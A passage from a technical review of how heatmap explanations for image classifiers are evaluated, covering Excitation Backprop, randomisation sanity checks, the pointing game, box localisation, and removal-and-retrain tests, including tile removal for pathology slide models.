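| Contrastive MWP map | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| Deletion mask at λ = 3.5 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Neither Excitation Backprop map changes, because the walk for "tumour" can still move only to h1 and the walk for "not tumour" only to h2. The same thing can happen in a network of any width. Multiplying all of a class's positive top weights by one number and all its negative ones by another leaves the shares within each group unchanged, so the MWP map and the contrastive map stay the same. Yet the balance between the two groups can decide whether the network predicts a tumour. The saliency map does change, but without its signs it can't show that region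 2 now lowers the score instead of raising it.

A randomisation test could easily miss this problem, because random weights usually change signs as well as sizes. In the three-region network, the MWP map stays the same only if the first top weight remains positive and the second remains negative. With symmetric random weights, that happens a quarter of the time, so the map would change in most runs and the method would seem to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

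### Contrastive maps and stopping early

One possible remedy is the contrastive map, which cancels what the maps for "tumour" and "not tumour" have in common. In the two-unit example, the difference is only (0.027, −0.027), but its positive part still picks out the first unit clearly after rescaling.

This subtraction works less well with more units, because the differences also converge. Suppose each of three units in a row passes 20% of its relevance to each neighbour and the rest to the unit directly below. Suppose also that the difference at the top is (1, −1, 0) for one class and (0, 1, −1) for another. At that layer, the first class's contrastive map would highlight the first unit, and the second class's map would highlight the second. After five such layers, the differences are (0.169, −0.010, −0.159) and (0.159, 0.010, −0.169). Both maps now highlight the first unit almost exclusively,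 because the subtraction removed the most persistent direction and the next most persistent one now dominates.

Sixt and colleagues likewise argue that contrastive Excitation Backprop makes the maps more sensitive to the class but does not remove the underlying convergence, and that additional fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. The subtraction can work well enough on GoogleNet, as the zebra and elephant photograph shows, but it may not work as well on a deeper network.

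Excitation Backprop also usually stops at a middle layer, while Sixt and colleagues followed relevance down to the input. Stopping early leaves out some of the matrices, so it should reduce the convergence. But the method still passes relevance through the fully connected layers of VGG-16, where convergence is fastest, because they are all at the top.

The mixed LRP scheme, which uses z+ only in the convolutional layers, gives some idea of how much stopping early can help. On VGG-16 its maps did change under randomisation, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in broad areas, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. A coarse map from a middle layer omits much of this detail, so it probably shows more accurately what the class contributed. On ResNet-50 the mixed scheme didn't solve the problem even at the coarse level. The last convolutional layers of that network have only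 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3-by-3 convolutions are enough to mix information from the whole image.

### Is the randomisation test itself sound?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question how well the test ranks methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they found that Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but outperformed the gradient when the highlighted parts of the image were covered and the drop in the output was measured. They suggest two reasons why the results differ.

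SSIM gives noisy maps good scores. The index contains the covariance between two patches, which is close to zero for unrelated noise, so a method that ignored the network and drew a new random picture each time would get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise in some respects, so part of their good score may come from this resemblance rather than from their dependence on the weights.

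Their other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so they still compute the same activations from the image. If those layers don't respond to an area of blank glass, no classifier built on top of them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the area blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also prove that large activations tend to keep making large contributions under random weights. If two groups have the same number of inputs but one group's activations are five times as large, their formula gives about a 6% chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next unit, given that the stronger group's contribution is positive.

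Skip connections preserve even more of a network's original output when a layer's weights are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore change little, so a large change would be a fault in the method.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM after randomisation. They don't apply to the z+ rule's failure on the random-class test, which involves no random weights. The network and all its activations are the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and only the class being explained differs. Large shared activations could explain why the two maps are similar, but hardly why they are almost identical. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should alter an explanation, and recommend using the similarity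 score only to decide whether there is an effect. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which develops its own variant of LRP, cites these shortcomings and treats the weight-randomisation test as a complementary diagnostic.

The choice of task can also affect the outcome. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network's map and a correct map for a trained network may therefore both highlight the digit, in which case their similarity is not evidence against the method.

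They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, a network classified either a digit or a shape added beside it. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Gradient and Guided Backprop maps highlighted the relevant object when the network was trained and both objects when it was random, so Guided Backprop passed this test.

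The objection is relevant here because a pathology tile, with tumour cells beside immune cells and connective tissue, is closer to these combined images than to a single digit. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged by example maps and compared trained networks with fully random or differently trained ones. Such a comparison shows that the map depends on training somewhere in the network, but not that it depends on the last few layers, where the classes separate. Yona and Greenfeld also didn't test Excitation Backprop.

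Zheng and colleagues propose that z+ maps and Guided Backprop maps show the information from the image that the network uses, rather than how important each region is to the decision. Their proof that random weights can pass back something resembling the input would explain why the maps still look similar after the weights are randomised. With trained weights, VGG-16 maps lost background details such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of a bird, so training does affect the maps.

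They also tested the rival explanations. Propagating from only the largest 10% of a high layer's activations gave nearly the same map as propagating from the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones, which counts against the idea that large activations cause the insensitivity. They then deleted most of the weights instead of randomising them, and the maps changed markedly, which counts against the rank-one account. This second result is less decisive because deleting weights can leave columns that are zero or share no inputs, and the theorem of Sixt and colleagues doesn't cover either case.

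Even if Zheng and colleagues are right, and the map shows the information that passes through the network, that isn't enough for a diagnosis. If the same information appears for both "tumour" and "healthy", a pathologist can't use the map to tell which part of it counted as tumour. The map may still be useful for finding out that the background has dropped out.

### What the test means for masks

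The search for a perturbation mask uses the class score directly, so changing the class or the weights changes its objective. In the three-region network with λ = 3.5, the best mask no longer deletes region 1 once the top weights change, because deleting it now lowers the score by only 1. Fong and colleagues, comparing backpropagation methods with perturbation methods, mention the insensitivity of some backpropagation methods as a limitation. Sixt and colleagues expect no rank-one convergence in methods that treat the network as a black box.

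Even with direct access to the score, a search can return the same map for different networks. If it starts on a plateau, it returns an empty mask for any network with the same plateau. A mask that does change isn't necessarily a good explanation. The fine swirls that make GoogLeNet miss a cup exploit that network's particular weights, so randomising the weights would probably change the swirls a great deal. A test that scores masks higher for changing more would then favour the swirls over a smooth mask on the cup.

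Whether RISE maps seem to change with the trained weights can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which builds explanations into a vision transformer for medical images, found that RISE maps made before and after randomising all the weights had a cosine similarity close to 1, although the order of the patches and the overlap between the highest-ranked ones changed considerably. In the example with two redundant clusters, RISE gave the clusters 1 and the background 0.75. If the clusters cover a tenth of the tile, the cosine similarity between this map and a flat one is 0.995.

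## Locating the object: pointing and bounding-box tests

A heatmap can change with the class and the trained weights and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Researchers often check for this by comparing the heatmap with objects that people have outlined in photographs.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, in which a program computes a heatmap for a class present in the photograph and finds the map's highest point. If this point lies on any object of that class, it counts as a hit. The score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over all classes. Zhang and colleagues allow a margin of 15 pixels around each object because some methods produce very coarse maps.

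Box localisation uses more of the map than pointing does. The test keeps the pixels above a threshold, draws the tightest box around them and compares it with the annotated box. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An overlap below 0.5 counts as an error.

A map can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a dog fills a box 100 pixels square, and a heatmap highlights only a 40-pixel square on the dog's head. The map scores a hit in the pointing game, but its overlap with the box is 1,600/10,000 = 0.16, so it fails the box test. A map that covers a 140-pixel square centred on the dog has an overlap of 10,000/19,600 = 0.51 and passes the box test, even if its highest point is on the grass 18 pixels from the dog and so misses in the pointing game.

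### The 2013 challenge entry

Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They expected a map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it to start a colour segmentation. The 5% of pixels with the highest saliency served as examples of the object's colours, and the 30% with the lowest as examples of the background. The GraphCut algorithm then divided the photograph into object and background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They repeated this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes.

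The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from annotated boxes. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the previous year had also used such boxes, and had an error rate of 50.0% on the same dataset. For a network trained only on class labels, 46.4% was respectable, but it's hard to say how much the saliency map contributed, because colour segmentation can recover a whole object from a few well-placed pixels. The error rate also includes misclassifications, since an entry failed if none of its five classes was correct, which happened on 17.7% of the validation images with this network.

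### Excitation Backprop in the pointing game

Zhang and colleagues used two collections of photographs, the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07 and 40,137 images from COCO, which has 80 classes and more crowded scenes. They took networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the output layer for the new classes. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. These are the scores for GoogLeNet, in percent:

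| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Saliency map | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| MWP map | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive MWP map | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row always chooses the centre of the image, without using a heatmap. This gives 69.5% on VOC07 because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found the same baseline surprisingly accurate on ImageNet, so it made the pointing game harder.

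Plain Excitation Backprop did about as well as the gradient. The contrastive version did better, especially on the difficult photographs. This makes sense because those photographs contain a second class, and a plain MWP map often highlights both classes. The improvement also depends on the network. With CNN-S, an older and shallower network, the contrastive map scored 78.7% on all VOC07 images and the saliency map scored 78.6%.

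The contrastive map depends heavily on the normalisation that makes each unit's shares add up to 1. Removing it reduced the score on the difficult VOC07 images from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below the centre baseline. In the three-region network without normalisation, h1 starts with 3 × 2 = 6 and h2 with −2 × 1 = −2, and the regions receive (12, 10, −2) instead of (0.5, 0, −0.5). The evidence for and against the class no longer cancels in region 2, because the evidence for it is larger.

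Zhang and colleagues also computed the two maps without normalisation, then scaled each to sum to 1 before subtracting. This scored 58.1%, still below the plain MWP map's 60.4%. Scaling at the end would give the right answer in the three-region network, because each map passes through only one hidden unit. With many hidden units, those with large total inputs probably dominate each map before it is scaled.

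The subtraction also helped the deconvnet, raising its score on the same images from 49.4% to 67.7% when each map was scaled first. Much of the contrastive map's advantage may therefore come from comparing a class with its negation rather than from the particular backward rule.

### Learned masks and small objects

Fong and Vedaldi ran the pointing game on about 20,000 COCO images. Their learned mask scored 37.5%, above the centre baseline (27.9%) and close to the gradient (36.4%), but below the older occlusion method (44.5%) and well below contrastive Excitation Backprop (50.95%).

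These figures can't be compared directly with those in the previous table, because Fong and Vedaldi used about half as many images and the centre baseline scored lower on their difficult subset (17.9% instead of 19.4%). Adding a constant to their scores wouldn't correct for this, because the gradient scored about 6 points lower than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and the contrastive map only about 3 points lower. If the mask's score were put in the previous table, the mask would appear to do worse than the gradient, although it did slightly better when both were tested on the same images.

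Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the mask often failed to mark very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on its area and roughness. For this test they used an area penalty of 0.001 per cell and squared the differences between neighbouring cells. Suppose an object covers 2 by 2 cells of the mask, and the network gives its class a probability of 0.05. A mask that deletes exactly those four cells has eight sharp edges. With the default smoothness weight of 0.01, the edges add a penalty of 0.08 and the area adds 0.004, while the deletion could lower the probability by at most 0.05. Blurring the object only slightly would give a better score, and the resulting faint mark may not be the highest point on the map. A large, easily recognised object can have a probability near 1, so deleting it can lower the probability much more.

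Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their mask to be competitive at pointing, because the deletion game seeks the smallest important region, which may reflect a misleading association in the data rather than the object itself. For the class "chocolate sauce", for example, their mask falls on the spoon, which would count as a miss.

### Why the ranking reverses for boxes

Zhang and colleagues tested box localisation with GoogLeNet on about 50,000 ImageNet images, each labelled with its dominant object. The error was 38.7% for the plain MWP map, 41.6% for the gradient and 57.0% for the contrastive map, even though the contrastive map was the best of the three at pointing. These rates aren't comparable with the 46.4% from the 2013 challenge, because the method received the correct class.

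The contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. That part is a good place to point to, but a box around it is too small. The plain map keeps the shared features, so it covers more of the object. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold for each method on separate images, and the best value for the contrastive map was zero, the lowest available, which fits this explanation.

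The ranking also depends on how the threshold works. Fong and Vedaldi compared three ways of setting it, each tuned separately for every method. The table gives the percentage of errors:

| Pixels kept | Saliency map | MWP map | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above a fixed value, after scaling the map to 0–1 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.0 |
| The highest pixels that make up a set share of the map's total | 43.9 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
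| Above a multiple of the map's average | 41.7 | 39.0 | 43.2 |

The mask has the lowest error of the three when the threshold is a fixed value, and the highest when it is a multiple of the average. The heatmaps are the same in both cases, so a difference of 2 or 3 points in box error is weak evidence that one method locates objects better than another.

### Re-runs with extremal perturbations

In 2019 Fong and colleagues repeated the pointing game with a common software library and added their extremal perturbations, the masks of fixed area that replaced the 2017 version. The scores are again in percent:

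| Network and images | Centre | Saliency map | MWP map | Contrastive MWP map | Grad-CAM | Extremal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC07, all | 69.6 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| VGG16, VOC07, difficult | 42.4 | 56.9 | 56.6 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 76.1 |
| VGG16, COCO, all | 27.8 | 37.7 | 39.8 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 51.5 |
| VGG16, COCO, difficult | 19.5 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 44.3 | 49.0 | 45.9 |
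| ResNet-50, VOC07, all | 69.6 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50, VOC07, difficult | 42.4 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, COCO, all | 27.8 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50, COCO, difficult | 19.5 | 29.4 | 43.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 51.5 |

Extremal perturbations did much better than the gradient throughout and had the highest scores on VOC07 with VGG16. But an extremal mask is almost binary, so it has no single highest point. Fong and colleagues therefore computed masks of four different areas for each image, added them and blurred the sum. They chose smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller. The scores are thus for heatmaps that combine several masks and use some knowledge of the objects' typical size, and a single extremal mask wouldn't give the same result.

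Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, showed how much the choice of layer matters. In the table above, the saliency map comes from the pixels and the MWP maps from a layer inside the network. Taking the gradient at its best-scoring layer raised its score from 76.3% to 86.6% on VOC07 with VGG16, compared with 82.1% for contrastive Excitation Backprop at its own best layer. On ResNet-50, the contrastive map still scored higher, at 90.7% compared with 83.9% for the gradient. Some of Excitation Backprop's lead over saliency maps in such comparisons may therefore come from the layer where the calculation stops.

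They also compared VGG16's maps for the most and least probable classes of 1,000 ImageNet images. For plain Excitation Backprop, the two maps had a correlation close to 1 at every layer, yet the method scored 77.5% in the pointing game on VOC07. A map that hardly depends on the class can do well when one object dominates the photograph, so the difficult subset is the better test.

### Pointing on transformers

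The gradient's results on convolutional networks don't carry over well to transformers. Nishankar and colleagues ran the pointing game on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a box around each object as the target. The saliency map scored 82% on ResNet-50, but 65% and 58% on the transformers ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S. A randomly chosen point scored 61%, because the average box filled 59% of the image. The ranking of the methods also varied between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35.

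They then measured the share of each heatmap's total that fell inside the object's exact outline. The saliency map scored 44% on ResNet-50 and 30% on ViT-B/16, compared with 18% for a random map, so most of its total lay outside the object on both networks. None of the six gradient-based and Grad-CAM-type methods they measured this way exceeded 60% on any network, even though some had scored 100% in the pointing game. Their benchmark didn't include Excitation Backprop or learned masks.

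*Playing the network backward* reports that its variant of the αβ rule, the family of LRP rules that includes Excitation Backprop's, located objects better on the transformer ViT-B/16 than every other method tested, including some designed for transformers. This configuration was the one that had located objects best, so the result is little evidence of whether it is also the most faithful.

Choosing the centre of the frame remains a strong baseline on newer data. *READ* (2026), which explains the predictions of video classifiers, found that a map fixed on the centre got substantial localisation scores for hands and objects without using the video, the network or the class.

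### The skis and the ski poles

Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures of GoogLeNet's maps. The map for "sink" falls on the tap, and the map for "skis" falls on the ski poles. They attribute these errors to how often the objects in each pair appear together in photographs. Both maps count as misses, which is reasonable if the goal is to find the named object.

A heatmap whose maximum falls outside the object may still be a correct explanation. A network trained on photographs in which skis usually come with poles can learn to recognise skis by the poles, and a faithful heatmap should then highlight the poles. Changing the method to move the maximum onto the skis would raise its pointing score but make the explanation worse.

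Suppose a network recognises skis from the skis themselves in 80 out of 100 photographs, and from the poles or the snow in the other 20. A perfectly faithful heatmap would score 80%, while a separate ski detector that never used the network could score 100%. For a real network, nobody knows what a perfectly faithful heatmap would score, so a rise from 85% to 90% could mean that the maps have become either more or less faithful. The same problem arises when researchers compare heatmaps with annotated tumour cells, if the classifier relies on the surrounding tissue.

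The pointing game also uses the map for the correct class, whether or not the network recognised that class. A hit can therefore come from a photograph of skis to which the network gave a very low "skis" score, even though there was no correct prediction to explain.

A miss doesn't show that a map is faithful either, because the highest point of a speckled saliency map could land on a ski pole instead of the skis by chance. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends combining the pointing game, which compares a map with a person's annotation, with a test that alters the image and measures the classifier's response. If blurring the poles lowers the score for "skis" more than blurring the skis does, a map that highlights the poles is a good explanation despite the miss.

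## Removing regions to test faithfulness

A removal test checks a heatmap's whole ranking of image regions, whereas blurring the skis and then the poles checks only two places. A program deletes regions in order from the highest heatmap value to the lowest and runs the network again after each deletion. If the heatmap shows what the network uses, the network's score should fall quickly.

The paper that introduced LRP did this by flipping single pixels in black-and-white images, so the test is often called pixel flipping. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs in 2015. They filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours until 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, had gone. Their measure is the average fall in the score along the way:

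AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions and L is the total number of deletions. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues plot a deletion curve, for which they remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and an insertion curve, for which they start from a blurred image and restore those pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. The curves can disagree, as with the two redundant clusters of tumour cells. A map that marks only one cluster does very well on insertion, because restoring that cluster brings the score back to its maximum, but it may do badly on deletion, because the other cluster keeps the score up.

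In the three-region network, removing a region means setting it to zero. For the image (2, 1, 1), the contrastive map gives a positive value only to region 1, and removing region 1 lowers the score from 4 to 0. The saliency map ties regions 2 and 3. Removing region 2 lowers the score to 1, but removing region 3 raises it to 7, because region 3 was evidence against a tumour. The table continues until the image is empty and lists both orders where a map has a tie:

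| Map | Order of removal | Scores | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (4, 3, −3) | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 0, −1, 0 | 3.25 |
| MWP map (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 0, −1, 0 | 3.25 |
| | 2, 1, 3 | 4, 1, −1, 0 | 3 |
| Contrastive MWP map (0.5, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 0, −1, 0 | 3.25 |
| | 1, 3, 2 | 4, 0, 3, 0 | 2.25 |
| Saliency map (2, 3, 3) | 2, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 4, 0 | 1.75 |
| | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 7, 4, 0 | 0.25 |

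A random order gives an average fall of 1.83, while the saliency map averages 1. The saliency map does worse than chance even though its slopes are correct, because the test removes regions, while slopes describe the effect of small changes. The ranking of the maps also depends on when the test stops. The contrastive map is ahead of the plain MWP map after one removal but behind it over all three removals, because it assigns zero to both regions 2 and 3.

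Samek and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They compared LRP, the deconvnet and saliency maps on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. LRP produced the largest falls in the classifier's score on all three, followed by the deconvnet. On one collection, SUN397, saliency maps did worse than removing regions in random order. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and they suspect that its slopes were unreliable on unfamiliar photographs. All five researchers had helped develop LRP, though they argue that the test doesn't favour it. They used LRP settings other than the z+ rule, so the result doesn't extend to Excitation Backprop.

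### The smallest box and the truck

Fong and Vedaldi measured how much of a photograph they had to blur to sharply lower the probability GoogLeNet gave to the object's class. For each heatmap, they kept the pixels above a threshold, drew the tightest box around them and blurred everything inside it. They tried eleven thresholds and recorded the smallest box that produced 80, 90, 95 or 99% of the drop in probability between the untouched image and a fully blurred one. At all four levels, their learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average.

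I don't think this result is much evidence about the other methods. The search for a mask looks for a small area whose blurring lowers GoogLeNet's probability, and the test measures the size of such an area. The mask is optimised for nearly the quantity that the test measures, while the competing maps come from methods that don't use blur. The result does show that the search works and that its answer still holds when a plain box replaces the mask. An infill that the search hadn't used would have made the comparison fairer.

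The box also penalises speckled maps. If a map highlights a square 40 pixels wide and one stray pixel 100 pixels to its right, the box grows from 1,600 to 5,600 pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi also edited a photograph of a truck by hand. Contrastive Excitation Backprop had highlighted the back bumper. When they blurred a box there, the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on their own mask, which picked out the upper half of the truck, lowered the probability substantially.

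For this photograph, the contrastive map was a bad guide to what the prediction depended on. The odds of the truck class rose from about 2.5:1 to 5.7:1, but this doesn't prove that the bumper had been lowering the truck's score, because lower scores for rival classes could produce the same rise on their own. One photograph also can't show how often the contrastive map fails this way.

### Lost evidence or damage

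A more general objection to removal tests is that the score may fall because the image is damaged rather than because the evidence is gone. A photograph with squares of random colour looks unlike anything in the training data, and networks often behave erratically on unfamiliar images.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

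The damage probably differs between heatmaps, so it would not cancel out in a comparison. Deleting the top pixels of a speckled saliency map leaves small holes all over the image, whereas deleting the area under a smooth mask leaves one large patch. A speckled map could therefore do well in the test by causing more damage.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the modified images. Because these networks are trained on images with flat patches, the patches alone should no longer cause errors. Removing the pixels that a better heatmap ranks highest should then reduce accuracy more.

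"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applies ROAR to 18 methods on three photograph datasets and trains five networks on each altered dataset. For comparison, it also deletes pixels at random and in the order given by an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random deletion, on every dataset and at every fraction removed. Without retraining, the same three methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad was no better than random deletion, and often worse than the single map it was meant to improve. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random deletion and tended to remove whole objects. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

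Excitation Backprop and learned masks weren't among the 18 methods, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) included extremal perturbations in a smaller ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. With integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy stayed high until 70% of the pixels were removed.

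Part of that lead probably comes from smoothness. When the experimenters smoothed their own method's maps, its results became similar to the two leaders'. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. This makes sense because a new network can often infer a missing speck from surrounding pixels, but not a whole missing face.

Retraining also means that the test measures how accurate a new network can be without the deleted pixels, while the heatmap is meant to explain the old network. Suppose a tumour classifier relies on a scanner's colour cast, and a faithful heatmap highlights the blank glass where the cast is most visible. If someone deletes the glass from every image and retrains, the new network can learn to use the nuclei instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the heatmap a poor score, even though it correctly showed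 what the original classifier relied on.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that when accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the colour-cast case, where accuracy stays the same.

Their own check on artificial data also has this problem. They generated points with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then deleted features in what they call the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone. They take this as evidence that ROAR is the better test.

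But all 16 features also contained a shared noise term. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other 4, and the least-squares solution for this formula generally does so. The fitted model therefore relied on those 12 features, and the test without retraining correctly detected the effect of removing them. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model doesn't need them, since it can cancel the noise using the 4 informative features alone.

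### The shape of the hole

Since the heatmap determines which pixels are removed, the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, and deleting the marked pixels leaves a flat patch on the same side. A retrained network can tell the side from the patch, so accuracy doesn't drop and the good heatmap scores poorly.

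They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask of deleted pixels and x′ the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Each I is the mutual information between two quantities, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure I(C; x′ | M), the information in the surviving pixels. I(C; M) is the information in the mask's shape, and the last term can cancel it only if the missing pixels can't be identified from the altered image. A flat fill makes them obvious, so the last term is close to zero and the left side includes almost all the information in the mask's shape.

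To see how much a mask can reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values from the pictures. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

They then filled each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the holes hard to detect. With a flat fill, the ranking of eight methods when the most relevant pixels were deleted first had almost no correlation (−0.01) with their ranking when the least relevant were deleted first. With the new infill, the correlation was 0.61. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, the new infill also moved SmoothGrad from worst to best of the four integrated-gradients variants. SmoothGrad's poor results in the original ROAR experiments may therefore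 be partly due to this leak.

The new infill also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of deletion. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD (RemOve And Debias). It took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR, and also has the advantage of testing the original network.

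*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD too, and ROAD's infill would also preserve a scanner's colour cast, as blur does. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead deletes patches with masks that depend on neither the image nor the class, so the masks' shape can't reveal anything about either. It also matches the training images to the test images exactly, which is hard to do for a classifier already in use because its training is over.

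### What the impossibility theorems cover

Removal tests need many runs of the network, which could be avoided if the heatmap alone predicted the effect of a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that such predictions can fail completely for a large group of methods. The theorems cover methods that, like integrated gradients, have the completeness property and are linear, meaning the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

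According to the main theorem, for any attribution value of a feature and any local response of the score to that feature, some model has both. In the saturation example, the tumour score rises to 1 at one cluster of cells and stays there. Another network's score might rise to 1.5 at one cluster and fall back to 1 at two. For an image with two clusters, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the tumour a value of 1 in both networks, because both scores end up 1 higher than they started. Yet slightly more tumour would leave the saturated network's score unchanged and lower the other's. Someone who knows only the value of 1 therefore has to guess which network it came from.

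The theorem shows that such models exist in a sufficiently rich class. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the assumption as one about complex functions with many linear pieces. The theorem doesn't show that a particular trained network behaves this way, or that the problem is common.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the three methods in their usual forms, because none of them is complete. The saliency map discards signs, Excitation Backprop's shares add up to 1 whatever the score is, and a learned mask has no fixed total. This doesn't make the methods any more reliable. The signed gradient does, by definition, give the effect of a very small change. The theorem doesn't affect removal tests either, because each run of the network provides information that the heatmap lacks.

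*Sum-of-Parts* proves a different limit, which applies to simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving values to groups of features instead of individual features. In the three-region network, a value for regions 1 and 2 together could record their joint effect, which a value for each region alone can't.

### Dropping tiles from a slide

With whole-slide images, a tester can remove a region without filling the gap. In multiple instance learning, an encoder network usually turns each tile into a list of numbers, and an aggregator network combines these lists into one prediction for the slide. The aggregator accepts any number of tiles, so the tester can leave some out.

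Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, used this to compare six explanation methods. They argue that leaving tiles out avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs altogether. It does avoid artificial patches, but the argument is more convincing for the early removals than for the last ones. If only 1% of a slide's tiles remain and they all show the same kind of tissue, the result may still be unlike any slide in the training data.

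The benchmark covers ten datasets: four for classification tasks such as tumour detection, two for regression tasks such as predicting a gene's activity, and four for survival prediction. For each dataset, three types of aggregator (attention-based, transformer and Mamba, a more recent design for long sequences) were trained on the output of each of two pathology encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, giving 60 settings.

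The explanation methods were these:

- attention, the weights that the aggregator itself gives to the tiles
- squared gradients, a close relative of the saliency map
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients
- LRP
- Single, which runs the aggregator on one tile alone and takes the prediction as that tile's value

For each slide and method, the researchers sorted the tiles by value, divided them into 100 groups and removed one group at a time, once starting from the highest values and once from the lowest. Each removal order produced a curve, and the area between the two curves measures faithfulness. They also included a random order, so each slide gave a ranking from 1 to 7.

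Single had the best average rank (1.8), followed by LRP (2.1) and integrated gradients (2.8). Gradient times input, attention and squared gradients had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and often did little better than the random order. Attention's poor result matters in practice because attention maps are the most common explanation for slide-level models. The best method depended mainly on the aggregator. Single ranked first on the attention-based and Mamba models, and LRP ranked first on the transformers.

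The two clusters of tumour cells suggest why Single does so well even though it scores each tile on its own. If the clusters lie in different tiles, either tile alone brings the score to its maximum, so Single gives both a high value, while the gradient gives both zero. Single should do worse when a prediction depends on a combination of tiles. This may be why LRP outperforms it on transformers, which compare tiles with one another directly.

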